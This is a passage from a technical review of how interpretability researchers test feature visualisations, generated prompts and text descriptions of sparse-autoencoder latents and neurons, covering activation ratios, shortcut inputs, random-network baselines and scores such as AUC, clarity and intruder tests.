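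High ratios can also have harmless causes, such as a prompt packed with French words. They can even occur when the direction has no particular meaning, since EPO without a fluency limit also beat a large corpus on random directions.

### Similar excesses in an image generator

Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from noise and removes it over many time-steps to generate a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted feature visualisation to a version of this model fine-tuned on pictures in different artistic styles. They visualised the raw channels of one layer and the latents of an existing SAE for that layer.

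They first found up to three time-steps at which a channel or latent was most often among the 20 most active. They generated a starting image with the model while adding the latent's decoder direction to the layer's activations. They then changed the compressed image by gradient ascent for 100 steps, using regularisers similar to those for ordinary images and two penalties that keep the compressed values within the decoder's usual range. Starting from random noise instead produced only noise.

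| Target | Highest activation | Activation on ordinary inputs | Ratio | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | 2.9–4.8 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur |
| Channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | 3.3–4.7 | Butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at the others |
| Latent 9984 | 10.6 | 3–4 | 2.7–3.5 | Coloured strokes from top left to bottom right |

The ratios are rough, because the ordinary value is a "normal operating range" for the channels but an observed maximum for the latent. Still, all three targets went far beyond their ordinary activations, but only latent 9984 gave a clear, consistent pattern. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski say the shared diagonal composition was not obvious from the examples alone.

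For the channels, they take activations far above the normal range as a sign that the optimiser found "adversarial maxima", meaning inputs that exploit the network without showing what it normally responds to. For latent 9984, they count a similar excess as part of what they call strong evidence that the latent responds to diagonals. The ratio can't support both conclusions. The cases differ in how the images look, how consistent they are across random seeds, and how well they match the dataset examples.

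Even that contrast is less clear than it seems. The dataset examples for channel 25 are all animals, including dogs, cats and bears, and its generated images are made of animal parts. One could reasonably say that the channel responds to animals and that the visualisation shows this.

### How did they choose the latents?

Szokalski and Modrzejewski evaluated the images by eye because, they said, there is no accepted measure of interpretability. They could have used a prediction task, as Borowski and colleagues did. An evaluation by eye depends heavily on which images the reader sees. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say they studied the first 30 channels and the first 30 latents, but of the six latents they feature, only latent 14 is in that range. The others are 9984, 10204, 10272, 10331 and 10538. Channel 1214 is also outside the range, and they don't explain in the set-up or the results how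 they picked any of these.

An SAE with more than 10,000 latents will contain some whose generated images match their dataset examples by luck. The method also produces several images per latent. With five seeds, three time-steps and two noise settings, of which the paper reports the better one, there are up to 30. If each image had a 5% chance of accidentally resembling the dataset examples, and the chances were independent, at least one would do so for

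1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

of latents. This matters less for latent 9984, because its strokes appeared at all three time-steps and across seeds.

The match with dataset examples isn't fully independent evidence either. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the method by keeping the settings that gave better-looking images. With weak regularisation, the image for latent 14 was a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. Stronger regularisation produced cables instead, which they considered an improvement partly because cables also appear in the latent's dataset examples. They tuned the channels and the latents separately and chose different settings for each, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the difference in clarity.

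During tuning, latent 15 also produced diagonal green strokes, and latent 14 produced diagonal cables. Perhaps all three latents respond to diagonals, or perhaps the method tends to produce them. Szokalski and Modrzejewski dismissed a house-like shape on channel 5 because it also appeared on unrelated channels with the same seed. Making the same comparison across 50 randomly chosen latents would show how common diagonal strokes are.

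A more direct test would be to mirror latent 9984's top dataset examples from left to right. This reverses the diagonal but keeps the objects, colours and textures. If the latent responds to a diagonal from top left to bottom right, its activation should drop sharply.

### Shortcuts in text

Prompt searches can also raise the score through shortcuts that don't use the pattern the researcher had in mind. *ContextBench* gives an example from its story-editing task, where the target is the model's next word instead of a latent. In one story, experts find a politician's healthcare plan either "rash" or "sound", and the search has to make "rash" more likely. EPO raised the score with a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which suggests the skin condition and has nothing to do with hasty policies.

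Shabalin and colleagues found a possible shortcut when searching for prompts that activate a Gemma 1 2B latent that responds to repeated tokens. One of the strongest prompts included "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", but didn't repeat it. They suspect that the search chose this token because the latent's direction makes the model more likely to predict it. This is plausible because Gemma uses the same embeddings for input tokens and for predicting output tokens. A token that the direction promotes therefore has an embedding that points partly along the direction, so adding it to the prompt can increase the dot product they used as a score. Running the prompt through the SAE's encoder with and without "shenan" would show whether the token also raises the latent's actual activation.

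*ContextBench* argues that shortcuts can be informative. If a latent responds to particular words rather than to a meaning, a prompt that exploits this reveals something true about it. For example, Neuronpedia's description of one latent was misleading, because the latent fires mostly on the number "1". EPO and its variants found prompts that activated it strongly, while GPT-4o, which relied on the description and the dataset examples, did not. For another latent, the top dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more.

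The argument is convincing when the shortcut also works in ordinary text. The number "1" is common in ordinary text, so it's easy to check whether it activates the latent there. If "shenan" activates the repetition latent only in a garbled prompt, it reveals little about what the latent does in normal use. *ContextBench* separates informative shortcuts from artefacts by reading the prompts, but reading alone can't show whether a shortcut works in ordinary text.

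The same problem arises when a generated prompt changes a researcher's mind. Shabalin and colleagues first thought that one latent responded to prohibitions, but the generated prompts were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their interpretation was wrong. They may be right, but the search could also have found a shortcut. Testing the latent on ordinary passages about meetings without prohibitions, and about prohibitions unrelated to meetings, would help to decide between these explanations.

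### Visualisations unrelated to ordinary behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified image classifiers so that feature visualisation produced unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, even though the units behaved almost exactly as before on photographs. In one classifier, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units in a layer gave nearly identical visualisations and accuracy didn't change. The second modification relied on the gap that a high activation ratio measures, because the added parts of the network responded only to activations stronger than photographs produce.

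These were deliberate manipulations by people with access to the network, so they don't show that ordinary networks behave this way. They are a warning mainly for auditors who use feature visualisation to inspect a model someone else trained.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified classifier, Inception V1. They visualised units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, and ran the resulting images back through the network. In each layer, they measured how well the activations for a visualisation correlated with those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the result:

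similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the correlation between the visualisation and photographs of its class, r_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.20, the similarity is 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of its class, and 0 means that it processes it like a photograph of a different class.

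The similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Some of the difference is expected, because photographs of cats share sofas and gardens that a good visualisation of a cat unit would leave out, but this can't easily explain values near zero in the middle layers, where many units are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment covered only class units, so we don't know whether SAE latents would do better. One could run the same check on text by comparing a generated prompt with a latent's top dataset examples, layer by layer, at the token where the latent is most active in each.

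Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum is rarely enough to predict its other values. Suppose two latents both peak at 40 on the same prompt, but one is active on all text about magnets and the other only on that prompt. Someone who saw only the prompt and its activation could not distinguish the two latents. Always guessing the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum gives an error of at most half the range, and for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

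But the proof concerns worst-case guarantees. It doesn't show that visualisations are useless for the networks people actually train, and visualisations did help people predict activations in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

Later methods keep images closer to photographs. Gu and colleagues edit real photographs, while *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generative models to produce realistic images without optimising each one separately. Realistic images are less likely to rely on noise, but their realism doesn't show that the network processes them normally. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining visualisations with other evidence, such as dataset examples. By that standard, diagonal composition is a good hypothesis for latent 9984 that still needs testing.

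### Would a random network look as good?

A clear visualisation is more convincing if the same procedure gives worse results on random directions or untrained networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* offers some reassurance about directions. It reports that learned latents got higher automatic interpretability scores than baselines that included random directions, even when the scoring used random pieces of text instead of the top examples. Individual dimensions of the model's residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

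Random networks are a harder test. Bricken and colleagues had already found many single-token latents in a model with shuffled weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE and use the descriptions to recognise activating tokens. Its scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was larger in small models. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

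Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Latents that respond to one or a few tokens are easy to describe, because the text already contains the pattern and a random network can preserve it.

*SAEBench* (2025) found a clearer difference between trained and random models on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly better on automatic interpretability, but much better on most tests that use labelled concepts. Some of that advantage comes from the model rather than the SAE, since a simple classifier applied directly to the activation vectors was right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

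Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They report that these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

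The comparison is a weaker criticism than it looks, because the best results generally come from the least random variant. That variant's decoder directions start out random, but training can move them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise that to about 0.6 within the limit. It can also freely change the encoder, which determines what activates each latent.

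The variant with a frozen random encoder is the most relevant to feature visualisation, because the search is for inputs that activate the encoder. Only about 30% of this variant's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. That is far worse than the trained SAE, but some entirely random activation patterns still have a plausible description.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When feature frequencies varied realistically, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, even though the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. A generated input could therefore show exactly what activates a latent even if the latent doesn't correspond to any feature of the model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of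 how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs.

None of these studies scored generated prompts. An obvious experiment would be to train an SAE on a randomised copy of a model and run the same prompt search on both versions. If latents in the random copy gave equally high ratios and readable prompts, neither result would be evidence that the trained model had learned the pattern. The experiment would need little compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, and at 80 seconds per search, 100 latents would take a little over two hours. Single-token latents would probably look similar in both versions, so any difference is more likely to appear in latents with many different peak tokens.

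### Checking a single input

A generated prompt may activate other latents even more strongly than its target. To find out, a researcher can divide every latent's activation on the prompt by that latent's own reference maximum. An invented prompt for a magnet latent might give these results:

| Latent | Activation on the prompt | Reference maximum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
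| Physics textbooks | 22 | 25 | 0.9 |
| Repeated words | 24 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Corrupted text | 45 | 18 | 2.5 |

The prompt beats every dataset example for magnets, but it is a more extreme example of corrupted text.

The number of latents above their reference maximum is also informative. If a new token comes from the same source as n reference tokens, its chance of exceeding a given latent's maximum is about 1 in n. For the SAE with 16,384 latents and Neuronpedia's 4.7 million tokens, the expected number of latents above their maximum is therefore

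16,384 / 4,700,000 ≈ 0.0035

per token. If a generated prompt pushes 50 latents above their maximum at one token, the model is in a highly unusual state, and the target's ratio says little about its ordinary role.

Small edits to an input can show which parts of it affect the activation. Thompson and colleagues' replacement test does this for each token of a prompt. A researcher can also edit only the supposed pattern, for example by changing "magnet" to "basket" throughout. If the activation barely falls, something else in the prompt is causing most of it. If it does fall, this shows only that "magnet" matters in this prompt, which may be a strange one.

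It also helps to look at inputs from earlier in the search, which take almost no effort to save. Gradient ascent on latent 9984 reached 10.6, but it may have first produced an image with an activation between 3 and 4. If that image already shows diagonal strokes, the pattern is present within the latent's ordinary range. If the strokes appear only above 8, they may be a product of extreme activation.

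The most important check is whether natural inputs with the same pattern activate the latent. The researcher should write down the pattern before looking at any more dataset examples, then collect ordinary texts or images that contain it and similar ones that don't. For the celebrity latent, these could be biographies of famous people from the past and of obscure people from the same period. Suppose the latent has a reference maximum of 40. If it averages 25 on the famous people and 2 on the obscure ones, the generated prompt has revealed something that the top dataset examples left out. If it averages 2 on both, the prompt probably activated the latent for some other reason.

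## How can text descriptions be tested with generated inputs?

Researchers can test a text description of a latent by asking a language model or an image generator for texts or pictures that fit it, then checking whether the latent responds more to these than to reference inputs. The generated inputs are not optimised for activation, so a strong response is less likely to come from a shortcut.

Testing a description on generated inputs can catch mistakes that dataset examples don't reveal. For example, a latent's top dataset examples might all be recipes in French, while its description is just "recipes". A language model given that description will probably write recipes in English. If the latent doesn't activate on them, the description is wrong or incomplete.

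### Three scores on one example

Suppose that a latent responds to text about magnets. In a reference dataset of short passages, its highest activation is 40, and 1% of the passages activate it above 12. In a random sample of 100 passages, it is silent on 97 and reaches 5, 10 and 20 on the other three. A language model writes five passages for each of three possible descriptions, and a researcher records the latent's peak activation a(g) on each generated passage g. Three scores are in use:

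diffusion mean activation = average of a(g) / reference maximum

activation rate = share of generated passages with a(g) > T

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

T, here 12, is the activation that only the top 1% of reference inputs exceed. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of all pairs of one generated and one random passage in which the generated passage has the higher activation. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Diffusion mean activation is named after the diffusion models that generate the pictures in image studies, but the formula also works for text.

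| Description | Activations on five generated passages | Diffusion mean activation | Activation rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "magnets" | 32, 28, 24, 16, 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| "physics" | 9, 8, 7, 6, 6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "fridge magnets" | 38, 37, 36, 35, 34 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Diffusion mean activation measures strength. It is the average activation ratio of the generated inputs, so, like that ratio, it depends on the size and content of the reference dataset. The activation rate measures how reliably the inputs reach a level that is high for this latent. Random reference inputs have a rate of 1% by definition, which serves as a baseline. However, if the latent is active on fewer than 1% of passages, the threshold T is zero and any activation counts.

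The AUC comes closest to measuring specificity. A latent that is always strongly active has a high diffusion mean activation for any description, but its AUC is about 0.5. The test is still weak because random passages rarely include near misses, such as a text about electric motors. "Physics" gets a higher AUC than "magnets" because even a faint activation ranks above zero, and one of the magnet passages did not activate the latent at all.

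The description "fridge magnets" gets the best result on all three scores, although it leaves out compasses, electromagnets and everything else that activates the latent. The omission doesn't lower any of the scores, because the language model only writes about what the description mentions.

### From image classifiers to SAE latents

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into an automatic benchmark for image models. It tests ordinary neurons, not SAE latents. An image generator draws pictures for each description, and the benchmark compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of photographs. It reports the AUC and a mean activation difference:

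(mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

The second score would be unstable for a sparse latent. In the toy example, "magnets" scores 8.6, but it would score about 18 without the one random passage at 20.

To check the method, Kopf and colleagues used units in the output layers of four classifiers, where each unit stands for a known class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct class name and between 0.44 and 0.49 with randomly chosen classes. This is an easy test because a random class usually has little in common with the correct one, and telling a beagle unit from a basset hound unit would be harder.

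*CoSy* then compared three ways of writing descriptions, on 50 neurons in each of six models. Depending on the model, average AUCs were between 0.73 and 0.96 for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, and between 0.44 and 0.65 for MILAN. Part of the difference may come from the test itself. INVERT chooses its descriptions by AUC, one of the benchmark's own scores, while MILAN tends to produce phrases such as "white areas" that an image generator can't draw well. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method that generates images of concepts in a similar way to CoSy, also uses CoSy for evaluation, so it may have an advantage like INVERT's.

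Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, applied the same test to language models and included SAE latents. They call the result clarity:

clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

A clarity of 0 means the generated texts activate the latent no more than random passages do. The random passages come from real text, because a language model told to avoid a concept may write about it anyway. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a latent that does not activate on any text would get a perfect clarity of 1. The software presumably counts ties as half, which would give this latent a clarity of 0.

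Two further scores, responsiveness and purity, use only real text. GPT-4o mini rates how well each passage fits the description, without seeing the activations. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the passages that fit and those that don't. Purity is the average precision, which falls when passages that don't fit have high activations.

The main experiments covered 1,000 randomly chosen units of each kind at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with descriptions based on top dataset examples:

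| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Latents in an SAE with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Latents in an SAE with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The latents in the smaller SAE did better than neurons on real text but worse on generated text. Puri and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that are nearly right but not precise enough. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the unit. The description does well on real text because the passages with the highest activations contain the word "belt".

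Generated inputs are therefore useful for identifying descriptions that are too broad, at least when most of the generated texts do not activate the latent. A sample of real text reveals this problem only if it includes enough mentions of ordinary belts.

### Is the description wrong, or is the latent unreliable?

A clarity score can be low because of the latent rather than its description. A latent might activate on some passages about magnets but not on others that look just like them, and then no short description will predict its activations well.

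*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this without using a description. From 2 million tokens of text, the method collects 15 passages that activate an SAE latent. Ten are the top-activating examples, and five come from a random sample weighted towards high activations. A language model writes new texts that resemble these passages, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Some latents in the paper have top examples with an obvious meaning but don't activate on many of the new texts.

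The score depends on the language model copying the right property, which the paper checks with human raters. It also counts any activation, however faint. If we scored the toy descriptions this way, "physics" would get 1.0 and "magnets" 0.8. The method leaves out latents that stop responding when their examples are cut to ten tokens on either side of the active token, so it can't evaluate latents that need a long context.

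Running this test before the clarity test would help separate the two explanations. If a latent has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a clarity of 0.3, a better description should be possible. If both are low, rewriting the description may not help much.

### High scores in two recent studies

Two labelling methods from 2026 reportedly did better on generated images than their competitors. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the activation rate and used it on ordinary neurons in three image classifiers. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the description "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98, while "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26 and was judged incorrect. A rate of 0.26 is still 26 times what random photographs would give, so round beards may share something with what the neuron detects.

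On ResNet-50, the method by Ji and colleagues had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best competitor. But their method includes a filter that calculates the average rate, discards every description below it, and averages the rest again. If half of a method's descriptions have a rate of 90% and half have 30%, the filter raises the average from 60% to 90% without improving any description. Without this filter, their average was 73%, which is still higher than 58%. However, their method also drops neurons without a clear preference, so the two figures may not cover the same neurons. A filter is useful to someone who wants only reliable descriptions, but a fair comparison would apply it to every method and report how many descriptions remain.

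The scores also depend on the image generator. Ji and colleagues tested a classifier trained on satellite images, which look different from the generated ones. Their method's average rate was 75% for this classifier and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's average rates were 43% and 57%. The lower rates for the satellite classifier may be due to worse descriptions or to generated images that didn't match their descriptions well.

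Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested both neurons and SAE latents in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. Their method looks for images that resemble a unit's top examples but hardly activate it, then chooses a label that fits the top examples but not these contrastive ones. For one latent, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all the top images contained a spider. The contrastive images included spiders and insects but no webs, and the new method chose "spider web", which activated the latent strongly.

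These are the results when every method chose from the same list of labels:

| Units | Diffusion mean activation, CLIP-Dissect | Diffusion mean activation, new method | AUC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 channels | 31% | 34% | 0.87 |
| ResNet-101 channels | 36% | 37% | 0.86 |
| Latents, SAE with a sparsity penalty | 33% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Latents, TopK SAE | 53% | 57% | 0.97 |

The type of unit matters much more here than the labelling method. The scores can also diverge, as with the TopK latents, which have an AUC of 0.97 but activations that average only 57% of the reference maximum. The labels may still be good, since most real photographs of a spider web would presumably also fall well short of the highest activation in the dataset. Reporting the average for those photographs would make the 57% easier to interpret.

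Bouanani and colleagues evaluated the 200 units of each kind with the highest average activation. For the SAEs, that is 200 of 49,152 latents. This selection favours latents that are active on many images, so the results may not hold for latents that rarely activate.

### Scores on real data

The alternative is to test a description on real inputs. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons, a language model reads the description and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, which takes less compute, the model predicts whether a passage contains an active token. In fuzzing, it predicts whether a highlighted token is active.

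Real inputs can show that a description is too narrow. If the latent is active on a passage about compasses, a model given only the description "fridge magnets" will probably predict no activation and lose points. But this works only if the sample includes such passages, and prediction scores can favour descriptions with other faults. Puri and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions came from a model trained to do well at simulation. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the others, and worse purity.

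Bouanani and colleagues found that the choice of test can also change which method scores best. They used an image-text model to estimate how well each real photograph fits a label, then correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. Linear Explanations did best on this test, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.24 for the contrastive method. Linear Explanations learns from the whole range of activations, whereas the contrastive method starts from the top images. The team had no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so this correlation was the only score available there.

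How researchers handle unclear cases also affects the result. Puri and colleagues have the language model rate each passage as not fitting, partly fitting or clearly fitting, and discard the partly fitting ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests descriptions written in a structured language, does the same. This removes many of the near misses that would distinguish a good description from a mediocre one. The judge is also least reliable on these passages. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not fitting, but on only 45% of those it rated as partly fitting.

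Some researchers compare a new description with an existing one instead of testing it against activations. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe an SAE latent from its decoder direction alone. In their best setting, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of a broad sample of latents. They point out that agreement doesn't establish correctness, since Neuronpedia's descriptions are also guesses, based on top-activating examples. Generating inputs from both descriptions would be a direct way to settle disagreements.

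### Scoring a latent without a description

A poor score on any of these tests could mean that the description is bad or that the latent has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, by Paulo and Belrose, separates these possibilities by leaving out the description. In their intruder test, a judge sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the latent, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

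The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 latents from a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average, or 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this testing.

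Among the scores that use descriptions, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with the human results, but detection had only 0.48 on the same latents. A latent with a high intruder score and a low detection score probably has a pattern that the description doesn't capture, or one that the judge can't spot without highlighting.

Paulo and Belrose also replaced the intruder with a passage that activates the same latent at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Passages that activate a latent strongly therefore often look different from those that activate it weakly, and a description based only on the strongest ones will miss some of what activates the latent.

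### Which scores notice a bad description?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 existing evaluation methods into a common framework and proposed two sanity checks for their scores. A good score should fall when labels are removed from some of the inputs a description covers (the missing labels test) or added to inputs it doesn't cover (the extra labels test).

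A simple case shows why both tests are necessary. Take 10,000 passages, of which 100 are about magnets, and a latent that is active on exactly those 100, with varying strength. We can damage the labels in each way and recalculate three scores:

| Passages that the description covers | AUC | Share of active passages covered | Correlation between "covered" and "active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 about magnets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
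| A random 50 of them | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| All 100 and 100 unrelated ones | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The AUC hardly changes when the description misses half the active passages, because those 50 are few compared with the 9,900 silent ones. The share of active passages covered doesn't change when the description also covers 100 irrelevant passages. Only the correlation falls clearly in both cases.

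Oikarinen and colleagues report that the AUC, the mean activation difference and recall (which looks only at highly activating inputs) each fail at least one of the tests. So does any evaluation on a mixture of top examples and random ones. They conclude that researchers can't rely on these scores alone, which applies to both of CoSy's scores and to clarity, a rescaled AUC. The failures also explain why "fridge magnets" did so well in the toy example. Generated inputs can still be useful, but a high score on them needs support from a test on real data that can detect missing cases.

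### Can inputs, examples and descriptions share one scale?

We can't use the activation ratio to compare generated prompts, dataset examples and text descriptions, because a description has no activation and dataset examples have a ratio of at most 1 by definition. We could instead extend the prediction test proposed earlier for generated prompts to all three, and measure how well each helps a judge predict the latent's activations on held-out inputs.

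This works in principle, and Gu and colleagues came close to doing it when they tested text descriptions and top photographs on the same pairs of images, but the scale has some problems.

A description's score depends on which new passages the judge is shown. Suppose that a latent is active on 0.1% of passages, and that a judge with a good description recognises 95% of these but also wrongly picks 2% of the silent ones. On random text the judge is right 98% of the time, which is worse than the 99.9% for always answering "silent". On a sample with equal numbers of active and silent passages, the judge is right 96.5% of the time, even though only about one in 22 of the passages it picks from random text would activate the latent. The researcher would therefore have to report results for random passages and near misses separately, rather than a single accuracy figure.

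Near misses have to be common enough in the test text to expose a label that is too broad. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* searched for the label that best predicted an artificial feature for mammals. When other animals were rare in the text, the search returned "animal", because that label was rarely wrong. When they were more common, it returned "mamm", the beginning of "mammal".

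The judge's ability also limits prediction scores. The same study failed to find a label for a palindrome feature because the language model couldn't recognise palindromes even when given the right label. A prediction score therefore depends on both the evidence and the judge. Comparing scores fairly would also need similar amounts of evidence, since fifteen dataset passages contain far more text than one prompt or sentence.

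Dataset examples have an advantage if the new passages come from the same corpus. This is fair if the aim is to predict ordinary behaviour. But a generated prompt may reveal behaviour that the corpus examples don't, such as a latent's response to a language that rarely occurs in the corpus, and the scale would not measure this.

Predicting activations does not measure a latent's effect on the model's output. Puri and colleagues measured this effect by amplifying each unit and checking whether the model wrote more about the concept in the description. Descriptions based on the words that a latent promotes scored best on this test, with 0.29 compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on top examples, but they scored worse on clarity, with 0.38 compared with 0.57. For example, "makes the model say north" could be an accurate description of a latent that promotes the word "north" but be of little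 help in predicting which passages activate it.
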